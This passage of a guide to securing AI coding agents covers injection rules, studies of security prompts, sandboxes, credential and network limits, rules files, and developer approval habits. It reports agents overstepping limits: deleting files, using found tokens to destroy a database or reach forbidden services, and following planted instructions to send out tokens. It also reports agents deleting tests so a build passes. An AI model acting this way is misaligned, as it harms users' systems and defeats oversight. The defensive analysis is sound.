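The CodeGuard rule on injection, Cisco's *Input Validation & Injection Defense*, requires parameterised queries for all access to a database. This invented C# code breaks the rule. It looks up invoices using an email address that a customer typed into a web form:

```csharp
string email = Request.Form["email"];
var command = new SqlCommand(
    "SELECT * FROM Invoices WHERE Email = '" + email + "'",
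    connection);
```

The program joins the customer's text to the database command, so the database may treat part of that text as an instruction. The required form keeps them apart:

```csharp
string email = Request.Form["email"];
var command = new SqlCommand(
    "SELECT * FROM Invoices WHERE Email = @email",
    connection);
command.Parameters.AddWithValue("@email", email);
```

Other languages have equivalents. The Software Engineering Institute's rule *IDS00-J. Prevent SQL injection* shows one for Java and applies to commands that insert data as well as those that read it. A parameter can only replace a value, so if the program has to choose a table or column name, CodeGuard requires it to choose from a fixed list.

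One line in the project's configuration file can make the build fail when code breaks this rule:

```ini
dotnet_diagnostic.CA3001.severity = error
```

CA3001 is a static-analysis rule for C# and related languages. It traces data from web requests through the program and warns if the data reaches the text of a database command. According to Microsoft, the analysis follows data across method calls only to a configurable depth, so it can miss longer paths. A developer can suppress the warning on a particular line, which Microsoft considers safe if the program always restricts the input to known safe characters. An agent could suppress it too, and OWASP warns that agents sometimes get a build to pass by deleting or weakening tests, so a new suppression deserves a reviewer's attention.

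Models already avoid SQL injection more reliably than many other flaws, so this check may rarely find anything. But it takes little effort to run, and it applies equally to human-written code.

### Why access control is harder to state as a rule

OpenSSF's sample specifies role-based access checks "where appropriate". Deciding where they are appropriate is most of the work, because it depends on each application's rules.

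Projects also organise permissions differently. Cisco's CodeGuard rule *Authorization & Access Control* covers systems that grant access based on a user's role, attributes such as department, and the relationship between a user and a record. An agent has to identify which of these the project uses before it can apply the rule.

GitLab's *Authorization code review guidelines* show how specific the conventions can be. In GitLab's code, permission checks can appear in web pages, background jobs and several other layers. Role files grant permissions, and policy rules may only remove them, with one exception. A new check could be logically correct and still break these conventions.

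Automated checks can catch some omissions. *A01 — Broken Access Control*, the documentation for a C# analyser, describes a rule that flags any web operation that neither requires authorisation nor is explicitly public. The invoice download shown earlier would still pass this rule, because it required a login and lacked only the ownership check.

A team has to write ownership rules specifically for its own application, for example that customers may download their own invoices and accountants may download all of them. OWASP recommends that people write the authorisation tests themselves. One such test could log in as a customer and check that a request for another customer's invoice is refused.

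### A security paragraph in 400 applications

Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, tested the effect of adding a paragraph of requirements like these to a prompt. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each built 100 web applications twice, for a total of 400. One version of each prompt described only the application. The other added a fixed paragraph requiring, among other things, parameterised queries, hashed passwords, secure cookies and access checks that limit users to their own data. Several scanners then examined the source code, libraries and running applications.

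The average number of findings fell from 20.1 to 13.5 per application. After adjusting for the tool, the programming language and the application's complexity, Andročec estimates a 35% reduction (95% confidence interval: 29% to 40%). The reduction was about the same for both tools. High-severity findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54.

Most of the reduction was in basic configuration flaws, such as missing security headers, poorly protected cookies and error messages that reveal too much. An application needs many of these settings only once, however large it is. This may be why the reduction was about 40% in the two simpler groups of applications and 26–30% in the two more complex ones, although the confidence intervals overlap.

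The paragraph did not reduce known flaws in outside libraries. High-severity warnings about libraries rose from 198 to 344, because agents added libraries to meet the requirements. The average application went from about three direct dependencies to more than six. Warnings per library did not rise, so the agents were probably choosing more libraries rather than worse ones.

Some of the additions were unnecessary. Andročec compared 38 pairs of Node.js applications whose descriptions mentioned no users, accounts or sessions. Of the 38 applications generated with the security paragraph, 36 included a login or session library, compared with 17 of the 38 generated without it. This is much like the problem OpenSSF warns about, since the paragraph required protections for features these applications didn't have.

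Naming suitable libraries might reduce high-severity library warnings. Three packages accounted for all the high-severity warnings that came only from newly added libraries, and alternatives to them exist. The 12 applications that used only such alternatives had no high-severity library warnings, while the 67 that used at least one of the three packages averaged 5.1. But Andročec made this comparison after seeing the results, and Claude Code had built 11 of the 12, so a new experiment would have to confirm the benefit.

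Nobody checked whether attackers could exploit the reported flaws. The scanners were unlikely to detect a missing ownership check, so the results are weak evidence of whether the access-control sentence worked. Andročec verified that the applications built and started but did not test all their features, so a security measure could have broken a feature without anyone noticing.

Cisco got a similar result with CodeGuard. *Can Security Rules Make AI Generated Code Safer?*, which a Cisco employee posted under the name thomas-bartlett, describes a test with GPT-5 on 2,717 short programming tasks. Giving the model access to 22 rules cut static-analysis findings from 415 to 264, or 36%. The reduction was 29% on the largest of the three task sets and 59% on the smallest. Most of the code had no findings even without the rules, so the share without findings on the largest set rose only from 91.2%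 to 93.1%.

Cisco wrote one of the three task sets to match its own rules, although the other two came from outside researchers. Cisco did not test whether the code worked. In one of its examples, the model switched to the safer JSON format from a Python data format that can run hidden code when a program opens it. That is good security practice, but the new function would fail if the rest of the program still sent data in the old format.

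### Telling the agent which flaw to avoid

The SusVibes results given earlier came from prompts with a generic security reminder. Zhao and colleagues also tried two stronger prompts with SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet, adding each to the same reminder.

In the self-selected version, the agent received the full list of CWE types in the benchmark and had to pick the most relevant ones before writing code. In the oracle version, the prompt named the flaw type that the task's security tests checked for, which a real team would rarely know in advance.

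| Prompt | Working (%) | Secure pass rate (%) | Secure share of working solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic reminder | 57.0 | 11.8 | 21 |
| Self-selected flaw types | 50.0 | 14.5 | 29 |
| Oracle | 55.4 | 15.1 | 27 |

Across 186 tasks, one of the two stronger prompts produced five additional secure solutions but 13 fewer working ones, and the other produced six additional secure solutions but three fewer working ones. Each agent tried each task once, so chance could explain gains this small. Some solutions that had been secure and working no longer worked under the self-selected prompt. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the agent concentrated on security and neglected other requirements.

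The agent was also not very good at predicting which types of flaw were a risk. It picked about seven types per task, although most tasks tested only one. Even when its solution was secure, its picks missed a third of the relevant types.

Naming the correct vulnerability type did not solve the problem either, since 73% of the working solutions in the oracle version were still insecure. An agent that knows to avoid cross-site scripting must still find where it could occur in the project and write the right check. Zhao and colleagues did not report results without the generic reminder, so the experiment can't show how much it helped.

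### Whether agents remember a flaw they have fixed

*PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether correcting an agent once improves its later code. The researchers built 14 sequences of small Python tasks, each starting with one where the agent had written working but insecure code. They showed the agent the failing security tests, without naming the flaw, and asked for a fix. After zero, three or six tasks involving other flaws, the agent received two more where it could make the same type of mistake, one a variant of the original problem and the other a different problem.

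Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all running the open model Qwen3.6, fixed the original flaw in 85.7% of cases. In a new session, however, they wrote the same type of flaw in 26.7% of runs, almost as often as agents that had never seen the original task (27.5%).

Keeping the original conversation open reduced the rate of repeated flaws on variants of the same problem from 36.7% to 13.9% when the next task followed immediately. On different problems, the rate did not fall (18.3% without the earlier fix and 20.0% with it).

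None of the agents recorded the lesson unprompted. When the researchers asked for a note in the instruction file, the agents wrote one in 28 of 36 cases. These notes helped with variants about as much as keeping the conversation open did. Nearly half of the notes referred to functions or fields from the original task, which may explain why they helped less with other problems. A team that records a review comment in its instruction file should therefore generalise it.

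Guo and colleagues then tested how specific a written requirement needs to be. They gave one of six levels of guidance to agents that had not seen the earlier fix. The examples below are for a task in which the program stores users' data in a cache and must not let anyone fill the memory. The percentages are averages over all the later tasks.

| Guidance | Example | Working but insecure (%) |
|---|---|---|
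| None | No security instruction | 27.5 |
| One-line reminder | Follow good security practice | 25.3 |
| All 218 principles in OWASP's checklist | The list includes "Validate data length" | 24.2 |
| Only the relevant OWASP principles | Three principles about the range and length of data | 23.3 |
| A principle for this class of code | Limit the number and size of entries in any long-lived shared store | 16.7 |
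| A check written for the task | Store the data only if the cache and the new entry are below fixed limits | 6.9 |
| A description of the reference fix | The same check, with the exact limits | 8.1 |

Only the three most specific levels had a clear effect. In 19 of the 27 later tasks, a general principle directly addressed the flaw. But an agent could follow "Validate data length" without also limiting the number of entries in a cache. Similarly, in the Django password check described earlier, an agent could compare passwords in constant time, as OpenSSF asks, and still return too early for some accounts.

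The last two levels require someone to know the flaw before the agent starts, so they mainly show how much improvement is possible. A principle for a class of code is more practical because a team can write it once and use it for many tasks.

Guo and colleagues' system, PRECEPT, writes such principles automatically. It starts with published principles, runs an agent on 507 training tasks and revises the principles where the agent fails. Each revised principle can specify when it applies, what the code must check and what the code must still allow. The system keeps a revision only if new runs suggest it helps without breaking too much working code.

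On problems outside the training set, the share of working code that was secure rose from 80–82% to 97–98%, and the secure pass rate rose from 37–42% to 48–51%. This took at least 35,600 agent runs for each of the three agents, which few teams would pay for, but agents got similar results using each other's principles. The principles sometimes did harm. One about filling in text templates also matched unrelated templates that used a different notation. When Codex opened that principle, its code failed functional tests in 72% of runs, compared with 33% of its other runs.

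### Why the studies disagree

Andročec and Cisco found that written requirements cut scanner findings by about a third, while the stronger SusVibes prompts barely improved the secure pass rate. The results are compatible, partly because the studies measured different things. Adding a missing security header removes a finding from a scanner's report, but the application may still have a flaw that exposes customers' data. A better header doesn't raise the SusVibes secure pass rate if the tested flaw remains or the feature no longer works.

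The type of work also matters. An agent that builds a new application chooses how logins, cookies and error messages work, so the requirements can influence those choices. In an existing project, other developers have already made most of these choices. Andročec explains the difference from SusVibes this way, and Guo and colleagues' results support the explanation. When Codex used the same model and had no guidance, 81.3% of its working code was secure on small, separate functions, but only 13.5% on SusVibes tasks.

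PRECEPT's principles did not help on SusVibes either. Of the working code, 13.3% was secure with principles learned from small functions and 13.0% with principles learned from SusVibes itself. The evaluation used 48 test tasks, each run three times, which may be too few to detect a small benefit.

Of 30 examined tasks where the agent's code worked but was insecure, about half required knowledge of how the project enforced security. In others, the general security principle applied but was incomplete. For example, in Jinja, a tool that generates web pages, Codex made the values of page attributes safe, as the principle required, but the flaw involved the attributes' names.

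The guidance also became a tiny part of what the agent read. An agent typically made 108 tool calls on a SusVibes training task, compared with nine on a small function. The agent loaded the principles on demand, so they could help only if it opened them at the right time. In 10 of the 30 tasks it never opened any of them, and in most of the others it did not return to them after it began editing.

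Different models may also respond differently to the same instruction. In Guo and colleagues' tests with Qwen3.6, a one-line reminder raised the secure pass rate by at most 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant. In the ETH Zurich experiments, a similar reminder helped newer models substantially, even in existing C/C++ projects. Andročec notes that a reminder in BaxBench helped reasoning models but not others. Stronger models may be better at working out what a general instruction implies for a particular piece of code. None of these studies gave several models the same requirements for both new applications and existing repositories, which would have separated the effect of the model from that of the task.

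### Requests in text and checks in the build

A written requirement makes secure code more likely, but an agent can overlook it or apply it badly. A build check can block every violation it recognises, as long as the agent cannot change or bypass the check. It makes sense to use both for rules whose violations a check can detect, such as requiring parameterised queries or banning passwords in code. The written requirement may prevent a failed build, and the check catches some of the remaining violations.

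Dependencies need a check even when the written requirements are good, because those requirements can lead an agent to add more libraries. OWASP recommends failing the build when a library has a known flaw, whoever chose it. (The section on review covers scanning before a merge.)

Requirements that depend on the project rely more on written instructions, and the evidence favours specific ones. For the invoice download, a team might name the function that checks ownership and require every new download to use it. The instruction should also say that accountants keep their access, because an overly strict rule can break legitimate features. In an early trial of PRECEPT, a set of principles written by a model led to worse results than no guidance because it taught the agent to reject valid input.

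Guo and colleagues plan to write principles like this for individual projects, using the functions that earlier security fixes changed, and show the agent these principles at each edit. They have not yet tested whether this works better than the general principles that failed on SusVibes.

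## Limiting what an agent can reach and change

A limit on access, like a build check, works even if the agent ignores its instructions. For example, an agent that has no way to log in to the production database can't change it.

An agent on a developer's computer often has the developer's full permissions, and OWASP points out that many developers also let it act without asking. In May 2026, six cyber-security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US jointly advised organisations never to give an AI agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks (Australian Cyber Security Centre, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026). Companies whose agents write much of their main product are probably already using them for riskier or more sensitive work than that, which makes it more important to limit the agents' access.

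### How a sandbox differs from an approval policy

A sandbox determines what an agent's commands can do, while an approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask for approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual for Codex, describes these as separate settings. The table shows some of the combinations.

| Sandbox | Approval policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Ask when needed | The agent reads files and asks before it edits, runs commands or uses the network |
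| Read-only | Never ask | The agent can only read files |
| Write in the workspace | Ask when needed | The agent edits and runs commands in the project, and asks before it edits elsewhere or uses the network |
| Write in the workspace | Ask about untrusted commands | The agent edits files but asks before any command that is not a known safe read |
| None | Never ask | The agent can do whatever the developer's account can do |

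Codex recommends the third combination for folders under version control and read-only mode for folders that aren't. The distinction matters because an agent that never asks for permission can still be tightly restricted, as in the second combination.

Codex enforces its sandbox with the built-in Seatbelt system on macOS, two standard isolation tools on Linux, and its own implementation on Windows. The limits also cover scripts and programs that the agent's commands start. This helps when an agent misjudges what its own script will do, as in the reported deletion of 48,218 files, because the operating system still blocks forbidden writes.

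An approved request can take a command outside the sandbox, however, so the protection also depends on who approves such requests and how carefully. (The section on approval covers this.)

Some organisations put the whole agent in a container instead. HMCTS's *Agentic Coding*, the rules of the courts service for England and Wales, requires developers to run agents in a devcontainer, which holds the code editor and keeps the agent away from other projects. If a team switches off Codex's own sandbox inside such a container, a malicious project could still take anything stored there, including Codex's login, so OpenAI recommends this setup only for trusted repositories.

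The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also advises against relying on one barrier. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports the agency's warning that the safeguards in a model or agent framework may not be enough in higher-risk settings, and that an agent could find a weakness in its sandbox. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the NCSC recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of how they are configured.

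### Files

By default, Codex lets the agent's commands write only in the workspace (the current folder and some temporary ones). Within the workspace, it makes three folders read-only: `.git`, which holds the repository's history, and two that hold settings for agents. Protecting `.git` prevents an agent from damaging the history a developer would need to undo its edits.

The agent can still make a bad edit anywhere else in the project. The default also restricts writing much more than reading, so the agent may still be able to read a password in another folder unless the team limits reads too. PocketOS lost its database after an agent found a token in a file unrelated to its task, and a limit on writing files would not have prevented that.

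OpenAI's internal set-up, described in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), adds the whole of `~/development` to the folders Codex may write to. Developers don't have to approve edits when a task involves two projects, but an agent working on one project can change all the others in that folder. If the developer who lost 48,218 files had kept the test copy and the original project under one writable folder, a sandbox like this would have allowed the deletion.

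The restrictions interfere with work even within a single project. Saving a commit changes the `.git` folder, so the agent has to leave the sandbox to commit. Some build tools write temporary data elsewhere on the disk, so they will fail or trigger a request for approval.

### Commands

Codex runs most commands inside the sandbox without asking, because the sandbox limits the harm they can do. Some useful commands have to run outside it, and OpenAI lets them do so without approval if their opening words are on a list. Its published examples are commands that only read information. They let the agent view pull requests and inspect software on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. OpenAI can also add rules that block dangerous commands or require approval for them.

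A command rule is a weaker control than a sandbox because the harness checks only the command's text against a pattern, not its effects. Even a read-only command can show the agent a log containing customer data or a password. Teams also have to maintain the list of rules, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that an incomplete or outdated list can give an agent more access than intended. Broader patterns interrupt developers less often but let the agent do more without anyone checking.

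### Network connections

Codex blocks network access for local commands by default. A team that turns it on can also turn on a proxy, a program that limits commands to domains the team has listed. With network access on and no proxy, commands can contact any site. If a domain is both allowed and banned, the proxy blocks it. By default, the proxy also blocks private network addresses, where companies usually keep their internal services.

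Similarly, *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) found that a list of allowed domains in Claude Code blocks nothing by itself. The sandbox rejects unlisted domains only if the developer also selects a strict setting or an administrator locks the list.

OpenAI's internal policy lets Codex reach OpenAI subdomains and a Microsoft login page, blocks the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. It also limits Codex's web search to an index of pages that OpenAI maintains. This makes the agent less likely to read text that a stranger has just changed, though OpenAI still advises users not to trust search results.

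An agent restricted to a list of permitted domains can still send code or secrets to any site on the list that accepts uploads, because the list doesn't control what the data contains. Codex also checks whether a permitted domain name resolves to a private address, but OpenAI says this check does not remove the risk and recommends further network controls for anyone who faces that threat.

The inconvenience is greatest when a task needs new software. To install a PDF library for the invoice download, the agent needs a connection to the site that distributes it. The cloud version of Codex has a setup stage that can use the network to install libraries, after which the agent works offline by default. If the agent needs another library partway through the task, a developer may have to change the setup and start again.

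### Credentials and the agent's own identity

OpenAI stores the logins for Codex's command-line tool and for its connections to other services in the operating system's secure keyring rather than in an ordinary file. Employees must also sign in through the company's ChatGPT workspace, so company-wide controls and records apply. These measures protect Codex's own logins, but not a database password that a developer has left in a settings file.

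Hosted agents can start with fewer secrets. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent begins work. GitHub has a separate store of secrets for its cloud agent, and the agent can't read the secrets a team keeps for its other automated jobs. The agent still has access to any secret its task requires, so the team also needs to limit what that secret allows.

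The joint guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys instead of a login shared with a person or another agent. The agent's credentials should expire when the job ends, high-impact actions should need a fresh credential, and the agent should not be able to change its own permissions. The guidance also recommends that systems check permissions at every request. It describes an imaginary company that gives a purchasing agent access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then approve payments, and the records look normal because they come from a trusted agent.

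According to DIGIT, the NCSC also recommends giving each agent a unique identity that distinguishes it from human users. OpenAI's published set-up connects Codex use to the company's workspace, which is useful for auditing but does not by itself give each agent a separate identity.

Detailed standards are still some time away. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project at the US standards agency NIST to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST has since published a summary of the comments, but its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments. NIST also plans sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents.

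Narrow, short-lived credentials take work to create and renew, and one that expires during a long task stops the agent.

### Branches and workflows in GitHub's cloud agent

GitHub runs its Copilot cloud agent on its own servers, where it can set limits that don't depend on a developer's computer. Only people with write access to a repository can start the agent, and GitHub does not show it comments from anyone else, so strangers on a public project can't use comments to give it instructions. GitHub also removes hidden text, such as HTML comments, from the issues and comments it passes to the agent. But an authorised developer might still assign the agent an issue that contains hostile instructions in visible text.

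GitHub's Copilot agent can push changes to only one branch. This is usually a new branch that GitHub creates for the task, whose name starts with `copilot/`. If a developer mentions @copilot on an existing pull request, the agent uses that pull request's branch instead. It can make simple pushes, but it cannot run `git push` or other Git commands directly, and it cannot merge its own work. A limit like this would probably have stopped the agent, recorded in Anthropic's log, that tried to delete several branches on a shared server.

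Code on a branch can do harm before anyone merges it. Many projects have workflows, automated jobs that build and test each new version, and these run the branch's code, sometimes with access to secrets. By default, GitHub holds these jobs until someone with write access has reviewed the agent's code and clicked a button to run them. A developer may therefore have to read code before knowing whether it passes the project's tests. Repository administrators can turn off the hold, and GitHub advises companies to tell them in advance whether to do so.

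GitHub also limits the agent's internet access with a firewall, which is on by default. The default list of permitted sites includes the main package repositories for popular programming languages, so the agent can install libraries without asking. This is more convenient than Codex's offline default, but it lets the agent reach more sites. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it.

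The firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its command-line tool, not setup steps or MCP servers (programs that connect an agent to outside services). GitHub warns that the firewall is not a complete security solution and that a sophisticated attack may get past it. It works only in the GitHub Actions environment. Companies can now run agent sessions in a faster "cloud sandbox", so a team should confirm which protections apply there before switching.

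By default, a repository's administrators can add sites to the list or turn the firewall off, but the organisation's owners can fix these settings for everyone. GitHub also suggests requiring a designated team to approve changes to the files that configure Copilot and its MCP servers. Without such a rule, an agent's pull request could loosen the limits on later agents, and a reviewer might miss that change among the others.

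### Three requests under OpenAI's settings

OpenAI's published extracts show how these limits work together on a developer's computer.

| Part of the configuration | Setting |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | Read-only or workspace writing, with no option to run without a sandbox |
| Writable folders | `~/development`, in addition to the workspace |
| Network | A few permitted domains, one banned domain, and approval for the rest |
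| Command rules | Some commands that only read information may run outside the sandbox |
| Requests for approval | An automated action reviewer decides |

Developers cannot override some of these settings. OpenAI puts the permitted sandbox modes and the network policy in a requirements file that only administrators control. It puts the writable folders and the choice of reviewer in an ordinary configuration file, so these may be defaults that developers can change. Administrators can also restrict the choice of reviewer, though the published extract doesn't show OpenAI doing so.

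Suppose an agent is building the invoice download in `~/development/shop`, and it first edits the file that handles orders. The sandbox permits writing there, so Codex makes the edit immediately, without a reviewer checking it first. A mistake is easy to reverse, and the team will see the change in the pull request.

Next, the agent tries to download an example from a website not on the list. The proxy blocks the connection, and the request goes to the automated action reviewer with some recent context. The command can proceed if the reviewer considers the risk low or finds that the user has authorised it. If the site were pastebin.com, the network policy would ban it outright. The extract omits the separate setting that enables network access for commands, but if access were off, the agent would still have to ask before contacting an unfamiliar site.

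The third request is to change an order in the production database, and no single setting in the extract forbids this. The result depends partly on how the agent tries to connect:

- A direct connection goes to an address that is not on the permitted list, so it should need approval. But the configuration includes a setting that OpenAI describes as allowing contact with the developer's own computer, and the Codex manual says that it also opens access to private networks. The automatic block on private addresses would therefore no longer apply if the database were on one.
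- A Kubernetes command that only displays logs or status can run without approval. One that changes the database does not match the published rules, so the agent would normally have to ask before running it outside the sandbox.

If the reviewer approves the request and the agent has a working password, only the database's own permissions can still block the change. The database will reject the change if the agent's account is read-only. The agent can still read customers' details through a read-only account, so a test database of invented customers is safer for ordinary development.

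Keeping agents away from production slows down urgent repairs, because someone with more access has to make the final change. The joint guidance accepts this delay for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as deleting important records. It requires human approval for these actions and says the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions qualify.

### Written rules with a matching control

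Developers often write a prohibition in the instruction file without setting up anything to enforce it. Yan looked at how many of these prohibitions Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce. Those controls include rules that allow, deny or require approval for a command, sandbox settings, and restrictions set by administrators.

Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files in August 2026. A program searched them for words such as "must" and "never", and a language model then classified 870 of the passages it found as security rules. A control counted as matching a rule only if it covered the whole rule, including the action, its target, any conditions and who had to approve it. Two security practitioners separately labelled a sample of 180 passages and then settled their disagreements.

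By this standard, 4.4% of the security rules had a matching control (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%). One practitioner also applied a looser standard, accepting controls that covered the right command or file but not the whole rule, and found matches for 14.3% of the rules. The language model's labels put the figure at 16.6%. The examples below show why so many rules have no match.

| Written rule | Matching control? | Reason |
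|---|---|---|
| Do not run `rails credentials` | Yes | A rule can block this command |
| Commit and push only when asked | Yes | The harness can require approval for these commands |
| Publish a package only for a release | No | The control cannot tell whether this is a release |
| Never commit secrets | No | The controls do not read the contents of a commit |

It was hard to tell from a rule's wording whether Claude Code could enforce it. "Never" and "do not" appear in both enforceable and unenforceable rules, and Claude Code doesn't show which are which. Yan suggests that harnesses show this next to each rule. Until they do, developers have to check the rules against the harness's documentation by hand.

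Some of the other 95.6% of rules may still be protected, because Yan counted only controls that need no extra code. That excludes secret scanners and checks on the build server, even though either could enforce the rule against committing secrets. Yan also didn't check whether projects had turned on the controls that do match.

The exact percentage is uncertain for other reasons too. The search found only about two-thirds of the security rules in 50 files that a practitioner read in full. Of the repositories, 58% had no stars, GitHub's rough measure of popularity. When Yan applied the language model to a second collection of files, its estimate rose from 16.6% to 25.1%. Larger companies may have different rules, but a permission setting probably could not enforce most conditions about intent or content.

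### One rules file at four boundaries

Yan's study did not test whether agents obey the written rules. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, ran Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model) on small programming projects. Each run had no instruction file, a 278-word file of coding and security rules, or a neutral file of about the same length with no checkable rules. Dhuri turned off permission prompts to study the file alone, so the results don't show what those prompts would have prevented.

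Three of the agents also faced three situations in which they might cross a boundary, with a rule about each boundary added to the rules file. In the first, an approved service refused a request, and a forbidden older route was available. In the second, the agent's token did not work, but a nearby file contained a more powerful one, and the project's documents described a destructive command. In the third, planted text told the agent to send its token elsewhere. For these situations, Dhuri built a gate, a filter that blocked and logged any request on a fixed list of forbidden requests. The table gives the number of runs, out of 15, in which an agent made a forbidden request.

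| Situation | No file, with gate | Rules file, with gate | Neutral file, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused request | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Destructive command | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Planted instruction | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The gate blocked the forbidden requests in all five runs where it was present, all of them OpenCode runs. In the seven runs in the last column, the requests reached the test service, which refused them in three. In a fourth situation, which had no gate, a project file recommended an invented software library. An agent added the library in one of the 45 runs, and that run used the neutral file.

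The experiment can't show whether the rules file reduced these attempts. The difference between three attempts and two is far too small, and Dhuri had set a minimum of 20 runs per group before drawing any conclusion. Dhuri had also planned to run the agents with and without the gate, both with no file and with the rules file, but an error in the run script meant those groups ran only with the gate. It is therefore unknown how often these agents would have crossed the boundaries if nothing had blocked them. The neutral-file runs can't answer this because they differed from the other runs in both the file and the gate.

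The rules file may have influenced one agent, OpenCode. In all five destructive-command runs without the file, OpenCode used a token it had found. In five runs with the file, no such token reached the service, although the gate blocked one attempt. This is weak evidence, but Yan cites other research in which removing one sentence about a task's scope raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%. Written limits are probably worth having, as long as the team doesn't rely on them alone.

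The rules file also lowered Codex's scores on ordinary programming tasks. Codex passed 99.0% of Dhuri's hidden tests without the file and 67.7% with it, while the other agents' results changed by less than 2.5 points. One rule required a special key on requests that a program might repeat, for example to prevent a second payment. Another told the agent to do exactly what the task asked. Codex wrote code that required the key even where the task had not mentioned it, and this code failed the tests because they never sent a key. Dhuri accepts that Codex's reading of the file is defensible. The tests reflect Dhuri's own reading, and the drop came from six projects, each run once.

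Models can interpret the same sentence differently, but the gate applied the same list to all of them. However, it can block only requests that someone thought to list. Dhuri also overlooked that the test set-up left API keys for four AI companies where every agent could read them. One run printed all four keys, though no agent used another vendor's key.

### Whether a rule asks for too much access

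To apply least privilege, a team has to know what access a task requires. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this by removing permissions. The system uses a language model to turn the requests in an instruction file into a list of permissions, such as reading one file or contacting one server. An agent does the task with all of them, then repeats it from the same starting point with one removed. The instruction file stays the same, so only the agent's access changes.

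Suppose *Y* is the code the agent writes with every permission and *Y₋ₚ* is the code it writes without permission *p*. *A* is the set of actions available in the first run, and *A₋ₚ* is the set available in the second. Aletheia treats *p* as unnecessary for the task if

*Y* passes the tests, *Y₋ₚ* passes the tests, and *A₋ₚ* ⊊ *A*

The last condition requires that the second run actually allow less than the first. Removing permission to read one file changes nothing if the agent can still read the whole folder. A file that requests *n* permissions needs *n* + 1 runs, and Aletheia flags it as suspicious if any permission is unnecessary.

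In the main example, the task is to rename a function, but the instruction file also includes a step to upload an archive to an outside server. The agent can rename the function without contacting the server, so Aletheia flags the file. It flagged all 314 malicious instruction files in the evaluation and three of the 85 harmless ones. On average, checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22.

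These results come from one model, GPT-5.5, and every test used the same renaming task. That task needs very little access, which makes an unrelated upload easy to detect. A failed run doesn't show that the missing permission was necessary, because the agent may have failed for some other reason. A team also can't safely remove every flagged permission at once, because an agent with two editing tools can lose either one but not both.

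Shi and colleagues also caution that an unnecessary permission is not proof of an attack. A rule for publishing new versions may need network access that isn't needed to rename a function, so a team would have to test that rule on a release before rejecting it.

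## Approving an agent's actions

Even an agent with narrow access sometimes needs to install a library, contact an unfamiliar website or change a shared server. Someone has to approve or refuse such actions. Until the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code and Codex mostly did this themselves or switched the checks off. Both products now offer an automated action reviewer.

### How developers answer permission prompts

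Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

Among the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and chance could explain the difference. However, developers who inspected diffs, which show a change line by line, less often approved destructive commands or changes to production settings without looking closely. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

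Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. One possible explanation is that these developers watch the agent as it works and rely less on the approval prompts, but the survey can't confirm this.

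These figures rely on developers' memories of their own habits. They don't measure mistakes, since approving a familiar, low-risk command at a glance can be reasonable. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions, so most would have had few records to check if an approval caused a problem.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. Most paid more attention when more was at stake. 77% checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 64% did so for requests they did not expect.

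A third of respondents had become less careful over time as approval requests repeated, an effect researchers call approval fatigue. One interviewee said that after enough similar requests, "I stopped caring". Salerno and colleagues warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may have been tired or in a hurry. The warning applies to any harness that uses past approvals to decide what to allow next.

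A refusal can be ambiguous too. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach complied with the refusal. Refusing to let an agent open a password file might mean "leave that file alone" or "do nothing that needs the password", and a simple "deny" button doesn't let the user say which.

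### What a high approval rate shows

Usage data is less flattering than the surveys. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. In March, Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% for permission prompts.

Anthropic thinks many users click through prompts by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate is weak evidence for it, because most of the commands an agent proposes are harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. The comparison with plans is also inconclusive, because a developer may reject a harmless plan that is too complicated or based on a misunderstanding of the task.

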